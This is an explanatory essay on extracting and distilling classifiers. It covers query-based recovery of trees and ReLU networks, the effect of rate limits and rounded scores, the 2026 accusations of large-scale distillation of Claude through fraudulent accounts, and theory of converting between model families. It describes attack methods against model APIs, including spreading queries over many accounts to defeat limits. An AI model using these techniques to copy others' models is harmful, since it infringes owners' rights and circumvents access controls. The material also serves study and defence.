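A decision tree gives the copier no such equations, because its score stays constant within each leaf and then jumps. But the score can serve as a name for the leaf, and the copier can use it to trace the tree's paths:

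1. The copier sends any input and notes the label and score.
2. The copier changes one feature at a time and searches for the values at which the answer changes. For a feature between 0 and 100, halving the interval 17 times locates a threshold to within 0.001.
3. Each new answer reveals another leaf, and the copier repeats the search from there until no new leaves turn up.

On BigML's service, Tramèr and colleagues recovered a 26-leaf credit-risk tree exactly with 1,722 queries. BigML also accepted inputs with missing features and answered from the node where evaluation stopped. Using such incomplete queries reduced the number to 1,150. The method can miss leaves that share a label and score. For a tree with 193 leaves but only 28 distinct answers, the copy agreed with the original on 92.45% of test inputs using complete queries, and on all of them using incomplete ones.

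### Copying with a network instead

Tramèr and colleagues mostly studied matched copying, but an appendix to their paper reports one mismatched test. The victim was a logistic regression with five classes and 530 parameters. A matched copy needed 530 queries to agree with it on every test input, and its class probabilities were correct to about seven decimal places. A network with 1,000 hidden units, trained using 5,300 queries, agreed with the victim on 99.5% of inputs, and its probabilities were off by about 0.01 in total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences over all classes).

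The network had 111,005 parameters, but 5,300 answers supplied only 21,200 independent numbers, because the five scores in each answer add up to one. Many networks could fit all of those numbers and still disagree on other inputs, whereas 530 answers left only one possible classifier for the matched copy. The network did well given how loosely the answers constrained it, probably because training tends to find fairly smooth functions.

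If the copier sees only labels and the copy's family contains the victim, learning theory gives a worst case in which the number of random queries needed to reach disagreement ε grows roughly in proportion to D/ε, where D is the family's VC dimension. A flexible family has a larger D, so it can need far more queries than one matched to the victim, even though both have an approximation gap of zero.

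The copier can use fewer queries by choosing inputs whose answers are hard to predict. Suppose the victim has one feature between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" above some threshold. Ten queries, each at the midpoint of the remaining interval, locate the threshold to within 1/1,024. With random queries this takes about 2,000, because most of them land where the copier already knows the answer.

*Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026) describes a similar saving for a single ReLU unit whose output the copier can see. Suppose the unit has d features and gives a nonzero output on a share p of inputs. A copier who queries at random needs about d/p queries to collect d nonzero outputs. A copier who finds one such input and then searches nearby needs about 1/p + d queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 100 and p = 1%, searching nearby reduces the number of queries from about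 10,000 to about 200.

When a classifier has many features and returns only labels, copiers usually query the inputs on which their current copy is least certain, as in the DatumBox study. Of the three methods that Tramèr and colleagues tried, this one worked best on logistic regression and on SVMs with a radial basis function kernel, but on neural networks it was hardly better than random queries. A network's boundary can bend in many places, so the copier may need many points near it before this method clearly outperforms random queries.

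### Recovering a ReLU network exactly

Cryptographers have even recovered the weights of whole networks, up to changes such as rescaling that leave the outputs the same. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) compared the problem to breaking a cipher and argued that networks would probably be vulnerable, since nobody designs them to resist such attacks. A ReLU network is linear within each region of its input space, and its slope changes where a hidden unit switches on or off. A copier who locates enough of these bends can work out the first layer's weights, then use them to find the next layer's.

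Extracting a small network without knowing its architecture is now practical if the network returns raw scores. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recovered a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 64 units, using about 8 million queries and 44 minutes of computation.

Copying is much harder when the copier sees only labels. A polynomial-time method appeared in 2025, but Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, showed that it can fail on deep networks. Some hidden units are almost always on, and finding an input where one switches can take exponentially more queries as depth grows. Ito and colleagues proposed recovering these units through their effect on the next layer.

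A year later, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, recovered trained networks from labels alone. The networks had four or six hidden layers of only 16 units each. Copying one with four hidden layers took about 5.3 billion queries, or roughly 390,000 per parameter. At Google's 2016 minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, that would cost about $2.7 million. The copies agreed with the originals on 98.5% to 100% of test inputs, which were random noise rather than real images.

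Defences against exact recovery also exist, but *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes an attack on one that its designers had presented as the first such defence.

### Whether hiding the model family helps

If the owner conceals the model family, the copier has to guess it. Tramèr and colleagues suggest collecting one set of answers, training a copy from each plausible family on part of it, and keeping the copy that agrees best with the victim on the rest. This mostly takes extra computation rather than extra queries. With 1,000 held-out answers, a single copy's true agreement is within about 4.3 percentage points of its measured agreement, with 95% confidence by Hoeffding's inequality. If the copier compares five copies on the same answers, the margin that holds for all five at once is 5.1 points. Path-following is an exception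 because each query depends on the previous answer, so the copier can't reuse answers collected for something else.

Tramèr and colleagues used this approach to fill gaps in Amazon's documentation. They guessed how the service handled multiple classes and missing inputs, and checked each guess by trying to copy a model. They also had to find out how the service sorted numbers into bins before classifying them, so they changed one number until the score jumped. For a model trained on census records, the whole process took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents.

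A copier can also infer the victim's model family from its scores. Suppose a two-class victim returns a probability p, and the copier queries points along a straight line through the input space. If the victim is a logistic regression, ln(p / (1 − p)) changes at a constant rate along the line. For a ReLU network with a sigmoid output, it follows connected straight segments that can differ in slope, and for a decision tree it changes in steps. The copier learns less from labels alone, but if they go from "yes" to "no" and back to "yes" along the line, the victim can't be a linear classifier.

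The number and width of a network's layers are also hard to hide if the service returns raw scores. Shen and colleagues guessed the width of each layer and increased the guess until the recovered equations fitted. For one layer with ten units, the fitting error was above 0.0002 for every smaller guess and fell below 10⁻¹² at ten. Earlier exact-recovery methods generally assumed that the copier knew the number and width of the layers.

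Ordinary copying doesn't require knowing the target's exact size. A copy with too many hidden units can give the spare ones zero weight, although it may need more queries to train. In the mismatched test above, secrecy increased the number of queries by at most tenfold and lowered agreement by at most half a percentage point. Secrecy may protect a decision tree better, since Khouna and colleagues' network copies of trees were consistently worse than their tree copies.

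### Rate limits, rounded scores and labels

The hundredfold rise in queries that Tramèr and colleagues saw with label-only answers applies to logistic regression with several classes. With two classes, label-only copying took about 20 times as many queries and produced a nearly exact copy. The factor was also about 20 for networks with 20 hidden units, but those label-only copies were less accurate too. The last column shows how long each copy would take under the limit of 1,000 queries a day that DatumBox applied to free accounts.

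| Victim | Copy | Answers | Queries | Agreement | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | matched | scores | 41 | 100% | 1 |
| Logistic regression, two classes | matched | labels | 827 | over 99% | 1 |
| Logistic regression, several classes | matched | scores | 260 | 100% | 1 |
| Logistic regression, several classes | matched | labels | 26,000 | over 99.9% | 26 |
| Small network | matched | scores | 5,410 | over 99.9% | 6 |
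| Small network | matched | labels | 108,200 | 99.2% | 109 |
| Logistic regression, five classes | network with 1,000 hidden units | scores | 5,300 | 99.5% | 6 |

The query counts are averages over several datasets, except in the last row, which describes a single test.

A rate limit doesn't prevent a matched copy of a simple model that returns scores, because the copier finishes on the first day. It would delay the mismatched network copy by less than a week. If the model returned only labels, the same limit could delay a copier of even a small network for months, and the exact recovery that took 5.3 billion queries would need about 14,600 years. These estimates assume that the copier has only one account.

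Rounding does little harm to a matched copy of a logistic regression. If the scores in the three-query example are rounded to two decimals, the copier calculates weights of 1.99 and 0.51 and an offset of −0.99. The copied boundary then crosses the x₂ axis at 1.97 instead of 2, and even with one decimal it crosses at 1.92. Scores very close to 0 or 1 are a bigger problem, because 0.999 rounds to 1.00 and the logarithm becomes infinite. The copier can avoid this by querying points nearer the boundary.

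Rounding confidence scores to four or five decimals had no effect on Tramèr and colleagues' copies of multiclass logistic regression models. Rounding to two or three made the copies worse, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone with the same number of queries. Trees were more sensitive because the attack tells leaves apart by their scores, and rounding can give two leaves the same score. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on most of the classification trees.

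Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding only on matched copies. Rounding would probably have made little difference to their mismatched network, because rounding five probabilities to two decimals moves them by at most 0.0125 in total variation distance, about the size of the network's existing error.

The effect of withholding scores from a mismatched copier is less clear. The copies in both MNIST grids learned only from labels, so they don't show how much scores would have helped. If most of the disagreement is an approximation gap, the owner gains little by hiding the scores; even exact scores would not lift a linear copy of exclusive-or above its 75% limit. If most of the disagreement is learning error, hiding the scores could make a flexible copy much worse, because it has more to learn from each answer.

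### Complex victims and large copies

Making a model more complex does not seem to protect it reliably from being copied. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that ensembles such as random forests would be harder to copy, but did not test any. Khouna and colleagues did copy forests, though with some help from counterfactual explanations.

The number of parameters in a model poorly predicts the number of queries needed to copy it. Tramèr and colleagues copied a face classifier with 412,160 parameters using 41,216 queries, a tenth of a query per parameter, and the copy's probabilities were off by only about 0.001. Each answer was unusually informative because it contained scores for 40 people. A network with a hundred layers can also compute only w·x + b, in which case the three queries at the start of this section would be enough to copy it.

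The copier needs more queries when the victim's decision boundary is intricate in the part of the input space that matters. A complex victim may well have such a boundary, and then a simple copy will fail, but the copier can use a large model too. Someone who wants free predictions has no reason to prefer a small one. A complex model is better protected against copiers who need a simple model for other reasons, such as a bank that has to explain its decisions.

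Exact recovery is different because the copier has to find every weight. Ito and colleagues used about 20 times as many queries on networks with six hidden layers as on those with four, but they also chose to collect 20 times as many boundary points for the deeper networks. The comparison therefore doesn't establish how fast the number of queries needed grows with depth.

### The 2026 dispute over language models

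The largest current dispute about copying concerns language models, which generate text rather than sort inputs into a few classes. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using its Claude models to improve their own. It alleged that they generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which would fit within one day of DatumBox's free allowance. Limits on individual accounts do little to stop a copier who has thousands of accounts.

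OpenAI made a similar accusation in a memo to the US Congress, alleging that DeepSeek was trying to free-ride on capabilities that American laboratories had developed. LB.ua's *OpenAI Anthropic і Google обєднуються для боротьби з копіюванням ШІ-моделей китайськими компаніями* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information about such attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

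In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing China-based companies of "aggressive, industrial-scale distillation" and of spreading their queries across different providers to avoid detection, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. Anthropic said it had by then disrupted further campaigns by seven laboratories.

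China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. According to Chen and Li (2026) in the Chinese state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese firms.

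There is some evidence that distillation is common practice. According to Thorbecke's (2026) opinion column, *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*, Elon Musk told a US court that it is "standard practice" in the industry. Anthropic also calls distillation widely used and legitimate, but it objects to how the laboratories allegedly got access, through false accounts and against its terms of service and regional restrictions.

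The copier in such a case doesn't need to know the victim's architecture, because any model that can read and write text can be trained on the victim's replies. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so we can treat it as a classifier whose input is the text so far and whose class is the next token. A reply of 500 tokens therefore gives the copier 500 labelled examples, and the alleged 16 million exchanges would give it 8 billion if their replies were that long. The copy also doesn't need to agree closely with the victim, because it is just as useful to a competitor if it solves the same problems in different words.

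The number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much the accused companies gained. They could have trained capable models without Claude's answers, and the allegations include no comparison with such models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector.

Stopping the practice would be difficult even if providers could identify every false account. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign buyers have been purchasing logs of other people's conversations from legitimate accounts. A copier can train on such logs without querying the victim.

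## When a simple model does reproduce a network

People were fitting simple models to trained networks long before 2017, often successfully. Boix-Adserà cites Craven and Shavlik, who extracted decision trees from networks in the mid-1990s to make the networks' rules readable. In 2006 Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil trained one small model, which needed less computation, to match a large ensemble. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean popularised the idea in 2015 under the name distillation.

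These researchers usually owned the network they were imitating, so they could query it freely, use its full scores and add the true labels. They therefore had fewer sources of learning error than an outside copier. This makes it more likely that a simple model's poor results are caused by the limits of its model family. Good results would show that the 2017 result doesn't hold in general.

### A tree with soft decisions

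In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) used a decision tree that can be trained by gradient descent. For an input x, each inner node computes σ(w·x + b), the probability of taking the right branch, and each leaf holds a fixed probability for every class. The tree outputs the class probabilities of the leaf the input is most likely to reach. Frosst and Hinton trained the tree on a blend of the true labels and the network's predictions.

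| Task | Tree, true labels only | Tree, with the network's predictions | Network | Possible agreement of distilled tree and network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% | 96.0–97.6% |
| Letters, from 16 measurements | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% | 76.9–85.1% |
| Connect4 positions | 78.63% | 80.60% | not given | |

The last column follows from the accuracies. On MNIST, the tree trained without the network could agree with the network on at most 95.2% of test images, so distillation brought the tree closer to it. In the grid described earlier, a logistic copy of an MNIST network agreed with it only 69.20% of the time, but that copy was trained on the network's labels alone, with altered images as queries. On the letters task, where the network was an ensemble, the distilled tree remained a poor copy.

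This tree is also more complex than it sounds. Each node weighs all 784 pixels, so the 255 nodes in a tree of depth eight have about 200,000 weights in total. A reader can follow one decision through eight of these nodes, but trees of this kind can represent many more functions than ordinary decision trees of the same depth, which test one pixel at each node.

High agreement may not be enough if the copy's answers affect its later inputs, as they do when it drives a car. One early mistake can take the copy into situations absent from its training data. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, describe a known bound on the resulting harm. If the penalty at each step is at most 1 and the copy disagrees with the network on a share ε of the situations the network encounters, the copy's total penalty over T steps can exceed the network's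 by up to T²ε. With 100 steps and 1% disagreement, this is 100, the worst total possible, so the bound guarantees nothing. Li and colleagues therefore trained trees to avoid the mistakes that would do the most harm later, and these trees earned more reward than trees trained only to agree.

### Reading a tree from the network's weights

Boix-Adserà asked when an algorithm can find a simple equivalent of a network efficiently. His definition of PAC-distillation (for "probably approximately correct") involves a source family F and a target family G. F is (ε, δ)-distillable into G with n samples if some algorithm A satisfies

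P[d(A(x₁, …, xₙ, f), f) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

for every f in F and every distribution of inputs. The samples x₁, …, xₙ have no labels, because the algorithm receives f itself. If f is a network, the algorithm receives its weights and can compute any answer it wants. Matched copying is trivial under this definition, since the algorithm can simply return f.

For networks that compute a decision tree, Boix-Adserà also assumes that a linear model can read the tree's intermediate steps from the network's internal activations. Each path from the tree's root corresponds to an AND statement, such as "the document lacks 'goal' and contains 'minister'". Let φ(x) be the list of all the hidden units' outputs for input x. For every such statement S, there must be a weight vector w, with norm at most τ, for which w·φ(x) is 1 if S is true of x and 0 if it is false.

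The algorithm uses this to search for the tree:

1. It lists every statement with one condition, such as "input 7 is 1" or "input 7 is 0".
2. For each statement, it trains a linear probe, which is a linear model that predicts from φ(x) whether the statement is true. It keeps the statements that the probes predict well.
3. It extends each of these by one more condition and probes again, until the statements are as long as the tree's longest path.
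4. For each statement S that it has found, it estimates v_S, the average of 2f(x) − 1 over all inputs, counting inputs for which S is false as zero. Here f(x) is 0 or 1, so v_S is positive if the network mostly answers 1 when S is true.
5. It assembles the tree with the largest sum of v_S(2c_S − 1) over its leaves, where c_S is the class that leaf S assigns. This sum is twice the tree's agreement with the network, minus one, so the best-scoring tree is also the closest copy.

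The search stays manageable because a network can encode only a limited number of AND statements in this way. For uniformly random inputs, Boix-Adserà proved that at most 2^(3k+4)·τ²·E‖φ(x)‖² statements with k conditions can pass the probes. This limit doesn't depend directly on the number of input variables, even though the number of possible statements grows rapidly with it.

He tested the method on random trees over 100 binary inputs. For each of five trees of depth five, he trained a small ResNet on a million labelled examples and then tried to recover the tree from the network. The practical version of the algorithm kept a fixed number of statements in each round.

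| Statements kept per round | Match with the true tree, over five trees | Average number of probes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69–81% | 7,930 |
| 100 | 87–97% | 71,525 |
| 500 | 97–100% | 289,190 |
| 1,000 | 97–100% | 539,362 |

An exhaustive search would take about 2.5 billion probes, and the largest run used about 0.02% of that number. In four of the five cases, its agreement with the true tree rounded to 100% of inputs.

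These networks are clear counterexamples to the claim that simple models cannot copy deep ones. But Boix-Adserà gave them a small tree to learn and they learned it, so the approximation gap was close to zero by design. He doesn't expect the method to work on arbitrary networks, and a network trained on real news stories may not compute anything a small tree could match.

### The same problem without the weights

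A copier who can only send queries can't probe the network's activations. Boix-Adserà notes that extracting a decision tree is NP-hard in this setting, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P equals NP. A faster query method exists for uniformly random inputs, but its running time still grows faster than any fixed power of the tree's size.

Functions that depend on only a few features are an exception. Suppose a network has 1,000 binary features but uses only five of them. The copier takes two examples that get different answers, changes half of the features in which they differ, and checks which answer the new example gets. Repeating this about ten times isolates one feature that matters. If k of the d features matter, learning the whole function takes on the order of k log d + 2ᵏ log(1/δ) queries, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. That is roughly 200 queries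 here for δ = 1%, ignoring constant factors. Learning such a function from noisy random examples is believed to take on the order of dᵏ operations, which is 10¹⁵ for these numbers. An ordinary copier can therefore make a simple copy of such a network by querying it, without knowing its weights.

Another of Boix-Adserà's theorems seems to promise even more. Suppose the possible inputs can be listed one by one, and F is perfectly distillable into G, which means that some algorithm achieves every ε and δ above zero. Then

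n = ⌈log(1/δ)/ε⌉

samples are enough, however large the two families are. For 1% disagreement and a 1% chance of failure, this is 461 samples. By contrast, the worst-case number of random queries for a label-only copier grows with D/ε, which is about 100,000 for a linear copy with 1,000 features.

The proof shows why 461 queries are not enough for a copier. It uses growing finite lists of inputs, X₁, X₂ and so on, that together cover every input. Perfect distillability guarantees that for each list Xₘ, some gₘ in G matches f on every input in it. The algorithm draws n samples, finds the shortest list that contains them all and returns the matching gₘ. If the inputs outside that list had a total probability above ε, the chance that all n samples missed them would be at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than δ.

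The samples show only which inputs are common. To choose gₘ, the algorithm also needs the network's output for every input in the list. It can compute these outputs from the weights, and the theorem doesn't count the time this takes. A copier without the weights would have to query the network for them one at a time, and with 100 yes/no features there are about 10³⁰ possible inputs. The theorem also doesn't apply to any pair of families with an approximation gap, such as linear models and networks that compute exclusive-or.

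If no perfect copy exists, even an algorithm that can read the classifier's weights may need many samples. In Boix-Adserà's example, the classifier always answers "no" and the inputs come in m pairs. Each available copy wrongly answers "yes" to one input in every pair, so the best copy does this on the rarer input of each pair. The weights don't show which input is rarer, so the algorithm needs at least m/2 samples to get reliably within one percentage point of the best copy. The logistic copies trained on letters probably faced the same difficulty.

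### Simple text classifiers trained on large ones

Adhikari, Ram and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Limits of Simple Learners in Knowledge Distillation for Document Classification*, came close to running the missing half of the 2017 experiment. They distilled BERT-large, a bigger version of BERT, into a logistic regression on word counts, with less weight on words found in many documents. One of their four collections was Reuters-21578, the newswire stories that the 2017 experiment used.

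The table shows test accuracy, or F1 where a document can have several topics. F1 combines the share of assigned topics that are correct with the share of correct topics that the model finds.

| Collection | Logistic regression, true labels | Logistic regression, distilled | SVM, true labels | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters (F1) | 74.8 | 83.7 | 86.1 | 90.7 |
| Academic papers (F1) | 64.9 | 71.3 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
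| IMDB, ten ratings (accuracy) | 43.4 | 43.3 | 42.4 | 55.6 |
| Yelp, five ratings (accuracy) | 60.9 | 62.3 | 59.6 | 72.5 |

The nine-point gain on Reuters is weak evidence that a linear model can learn much of what BERT has learned, because an SVM trained without BERT did better still. If that SVM was linear, as text SVMs usually are, it was the same kind of model as logistic regression, and the original logistic regression was badly trained. The distilled model also had three times as much training text, because Adhikari and colleagues added altered versions of the stories. On the academic papers, the distilled model did beat the SVM, so BERT's scores may have helped there.

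On IMDB reviews, distillation didn't help logistic regression. With the same teacher, a small convolutional network improved from 42.7% to 48.3%. An LSTM, which reads words in order and carries a memory forward, reached 53.7%, less than two points below BERT-large. The LSTM followed an approach from *Distilling Task-Specific Knowledge from BERT into Simple Neural Networks* (2019). Since all three had the same teacher and documents, logistic regression probably failed to improve because of its model family or its features.

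Adhikari and colleagues did not measure agreement, and these accuracies constrain it only loosely. On Yelp, the distilled logistic regression could have agreed with BERT on anywhere from 35% to 90% of reviews.

A bag of short phrases can do much better than a bag of single words. In *Sparse Distillation* (2021), Ye, Khabsa and colleagues distilled RoBERTa-Large, a successor to BERT, into a model that averages stored vectors for every phrase of one to four words in the text. Two ordinary layers then turn the average into a class. The model can tell "not bad" from "bad", but it ignores how phrases are arranged in the text.

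| Task | Phrase model, true labels | Phrase model, distilled | RoBERTa-Large | Possible agreement of distilled model and RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, positive or negative | 88.3% | 93.2% | 96.3% | 89.5–96.9% |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 79.5% | 86.4% | 96.2% | 82.6–90.2% |
| Question types (TREC) | 78.4% | 91.8% | 94.8% | 86.6–97.0% |
| News topics (AGNews) | 91.1% | 90.6% | 95.4% | 86.0–95.2% |
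| Toxic news comments | 95.7% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 92.6–100% |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | 92.2% | 94.0% | 94.1% | 88.1–99.9% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 82.0% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 76.2–92.0% |

In classifying question types, the phrase model trained on true labels could agree with RoBERTa on at most 83.6% of questions, so the distilled version must have been a closer copy. The toxicity results are less impressive than they look, because the phrase model was almost as accurate when trained without RoBERTa. The model did worse on duplicate questions, where it has to compare two sentences rather than spot telling phrases.

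These copies took little compute to run, but the phrase model had a billion parameters, almost three times as many as RoBERTa-Large. It also needed RoBERTa's scores for between 37 million and 418 million unlabelled texts, depending on the task. At Google's 2016 minimum price, the 75 million queries for the IMDB copy would have cost $37,500. Someone limited to a few thousand labels might well conclude that the same model couldn't imitate RoBERTa.

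### Trees that copy tabular foundation models

The most accurate classifiers for tabular data now include large networks called tabular foundation models. Developers pretrain them on many artificial tables. To classify a new row, such a model reads the whole labelled table along with the row. This is slow, so companies have an incentive to distill it into a faster model.

Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues did this on 153 datasets in *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026). They measured AUC, which for two classes is the probability that a model scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one (0.5 is chance). Their best teacher, TabICLv2, averaged 0.908. XGBoost, a tree model of the same kind as LightGBM, averaged 0.872 when trained on the true labels and 0.882 when distilled from TabICLv2. Distillation closed a little over a quarter of the gap to the teacher.

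Tanna and colleagues also describe the distilled trees as retaining 96.5% of the teacher's AUC. But XGBoost trained without any teacher already reaches about 95% of the teacher's AUC.

The tree copies beat the network copies, even though trees look simpler, which is the opposite of the 2017 claim. A small feedforward network distilled from TabICLv2 averaged only 0.842. The training method may partly explain this result, since Tanna and colleagues' network copies did better on five small datasets when trained on the true labels instead of the teacher's scores. The tree copies were also not small, with up to 300 trees of depth six, or 19,200 leaves.

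On a few datasets, the copy outperformed its teacher. On one with nine features and 1,104 examples, an XGBoost copy reached an AUC of 0.774, against the teacher's 0.766. A copy with a higher AUC must rank some examples differently from its teacher, so this copy predicted better without imitating its teacher exactly. On a dataset with 1,558 features, the copy did worse than its teacher, with an AUC of 0.950 against 0.972.

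The same experiments show the danger of querying a classifier with its own training data. When a tabular foundation model classifies a row whose label is already in its table, it puts more than 99.9% of the probability on that label. Because the model is recalling the label, its output contains almost no information about how it classifies new rows. Tanna and colleagues avoided this by splitting each table into five parts and having the teacher label each part using only the other four. If the 2017 copier queried the classifiers it copied with their own training stories, a milder version of this problem may have affected the results.

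Commercial developers now offer such copies as a standard feature. Prior Labs reports in *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) that, on the company's own benchmark, its distilled networks and tree ensembles outperformed conventional tree models tuned for an hour. *TabPFN-3* (2026) still offers the copies and reports that they respond in under a millisecond. *TabDistill* (2025) found that small networks distilled from transformers sometimes beat the original transformer when there were few labelled examples, though their advantage over conventional models shrank as the number of examples grew.

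### Whether training favours simple functions

One possible reason for these successes is that training tends to produce networks less complex than their size allows. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues tested this in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) by comparing networks at different points in training with linear classifiers.

They needed a measure that matching accuracy alone could not satisfy. Let F be the network's answer, L the linear classifier's answer and Y the true label. The mutual information I(F; Y) is the number of bits that F reveals about Y, and I(F; Y | L) is the number it reveals to someone who already knows L. The difference,

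μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L),

is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier accounts for.

One task was to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. When the network first matched the best linear classifier's performance, that classifier accounted for 79% of the network's success. A classifier with the same performance but random mistakes would account for only 52%. On an artificial task that combined a linear rule with a sine wave, the figures were 74% and 27%. The networks had therefore learned something close to a particular linear classifier, not just a function with the same accuracy.

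*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) gives a related account based on the data, in which networks first use simple statistics of the inputs and add more complicated ones as training continues. In text, the simplest statistics would include how often each word occurs in each class, which is all that naive Bayes uses.

But a victim is usually a fully trained network. Nakkiran and colleagues found that networks keep the linear part of what they have learned and add nonlinear parts to it. On a task that divides the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, the best linear classifier was about 58% accurate and an 18-layer ResNet was over 90% accurate. A linear copy that agreed with the ResNet on more than 68% of images would be more than 58% accurate, and so would beat the best linear classifier. This ordinary trained network therefore has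 an approximation gap of at least about 32% for linear copies, without any artificial construction such as parity.

The same reasoning applies to any copy family S. Let e_S be the lowest error rate on the task that any member of S can reach, and let e_t be the victim's error rate. Then

e_S − e_t ≤ approximation gap ≤ e_S + e_t.

These are the earlier limits on the disagreement between two classifiers, applied to a whole family. When the victim is very accurate, both limits are close to e_S. A simple model can then closely copy the network if and only if some model in its family does the task well. A preference for simple functions early in training cannot change this.

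When the victim is less accurate, the limits on agreement are far apart, so equal accuracy guarantees very little. Even RoBERTa and its distilled copy, both 96.3% accurate on toxic news comments, might have agreed on only about 92.9% of them if their mistakes were independent.

Agreement on ordinary inputs also doesn't mean the network is simple everywhere. Nakkiran and colleagues trained a network on points close to a single line, labeled by a linear rule but with 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier predicted the network's answers well on such points. Away from them, the network's boundary was strongly curved, so a linear copy could match the network on ordinary data and still predict its response to an unusual input poorly.

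## Which families can imitate which

Linear models cannot closely copy an ordinary image network, but a small decision tree can reproduce a network that happened to learn a function such a tree can represent. These results concern particular victims, while a general answer has to cover every member of the victim's family, every distribution of inputs, and the resources the conversion requires.

### An ordering of model families

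Boix-Adserà orders families of models by whether one converts efficiently into another. Family F stands below family G, written F ≲ G, if an algorithm can turn any F-model into a G-model that disagrees with it as rarely as required. The algorithm's running time and the number of samples it uses must be polynomial in the model's size and the accuracy demanded. As in PAC-distillation generally, the algorithm can read the F-model's weights, so the ordering applies to a model's owner, not to a copier who can only query it.

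The relation is transitive. Suppose F ≲ G and G ≲ H. Convert f into g with disagreement at most ε₁, then g into h with disagreement at most ε₂. Wherever h and f differ, either h differs from g or g differs from f, so

d(h, f) ≤ d(h, g) + d(g, f) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂.

The two failure probabilities add up in the same way. The total time stays polynomial because the first algorithm runs in polynomial time, so the g it outputs has at most polynomial size.

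The constructions given earlier show that two-class naive Bayes ≲ linear classifiers ≲ ReLU networks, so two-class naive Bayes ≲ ReLU networks by transitivity. They also show that decision trees on word counts ≲ ReLU networks and that nearest-neighbour classifiers ≲ networks of threshold units. Kernel SVMs need more care, because the inputs might be concentrated where the SVM's score is so close to zero that a tiny approximation error changes the class.

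Boix-Adserà's own links mostly run the other way, from networks to simpler models, and each covers only certain networks:

- Networks that compute a function of k features convert into an explicit table of that function.
- Such a table converts into a decision tree of depth k.
- Networks that compute a small tree, and whose activations encode its steps linearly, convert into that tree.

Because these conversions are transitive, the networks in the first link can also be converted to trees. Boix-Adserà lists linear and polynomial threshold functions, nearest neighbours and logical circuits as families whose conversions to and from other families still need to be worked out, and asks for proofs that some conversions are impossible.

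### When only the best available fit is required

Transitivity fails for agnostic distillation, where the converter only has to come close to the best model in the target family. A small change to the earlier paired-input example gives a counterexample. Let F contain only the classifier that always outputs "no", and G only the one that always outputs "yes". Let H contain the classifier in G and every classifier that outputs "yes" for exactly one input in each pair.

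Converting F into G is trivial because G has only one classifier, and converting G into H is trivial because H contains that same classifier. But the best copy of "always no" in H depends, as before, on which input of each pair is rarer, and this can be learned only from samples. With 40 yes/no features there are 2³⁹ pairs, and getting reliably within one percentage point of the best copy takes at least 270 billion samples. Converting through G requires no samples, but it produces "always yes", which disagrees with "always no" on every input.

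A classifier f can be copied in two steps, first with a model g from one family and then by copying g with a model h from another family, H. If g disagrees with f on at most ε₁ of inputs, and h's disagreement rate with g is within ε₂ of the best possible in H, then h's disagreement rate with f is within 2ε₁ + ε₂ of the best possible in H. The ε₁ counts twice because replacing f with g can make h look better than it is and the best copy of f look worse. For example, if a network agrees with an SVM on 98% of inputs, and a tree fitted to the network is within one percentage point of the best tree copy of the network, then that tree is within five points of the best tree copy of the SVM. A copier who pays for queries to the original can therefore make a good network copy first and then query the network for free.

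### Families that neither contain nor imitate each other

Linear classifiers and decision trees are incomparable in this ordering because neither family can always imitate the other. The exclusive-or example shows that some trees cannot be converted into linear classifiers. A short calculation shows that even very large trees fail to imitate the majority vote of 101 random bits, which a linear classifier can compute.

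Write each bit as +1 or −1, let M be their sum, and let s(x) be a tree's answer, also +1 or −1. Only the bits the tree reads contribute to the average of s(x)·M, because the others average out to zero. That average is at most the square root of the average number of bits read, which is at most log₂ of the number of leaves. For the majority vote of 101 bits, the average of s(x)·M is about 8.04. A tree that disagrees with the vote on 1% of inputs can fall short of this by at most 2√(0.01 × 101) ≈ 2.01, so its average is at least about 6.03. It therefore needs log₂(leaves) ≥ 6.03², or more than 80 billion leaves. The required log₂(leaves) grows in proportion to the number of bits, so no polynomial-time algorithm could write the tree down.

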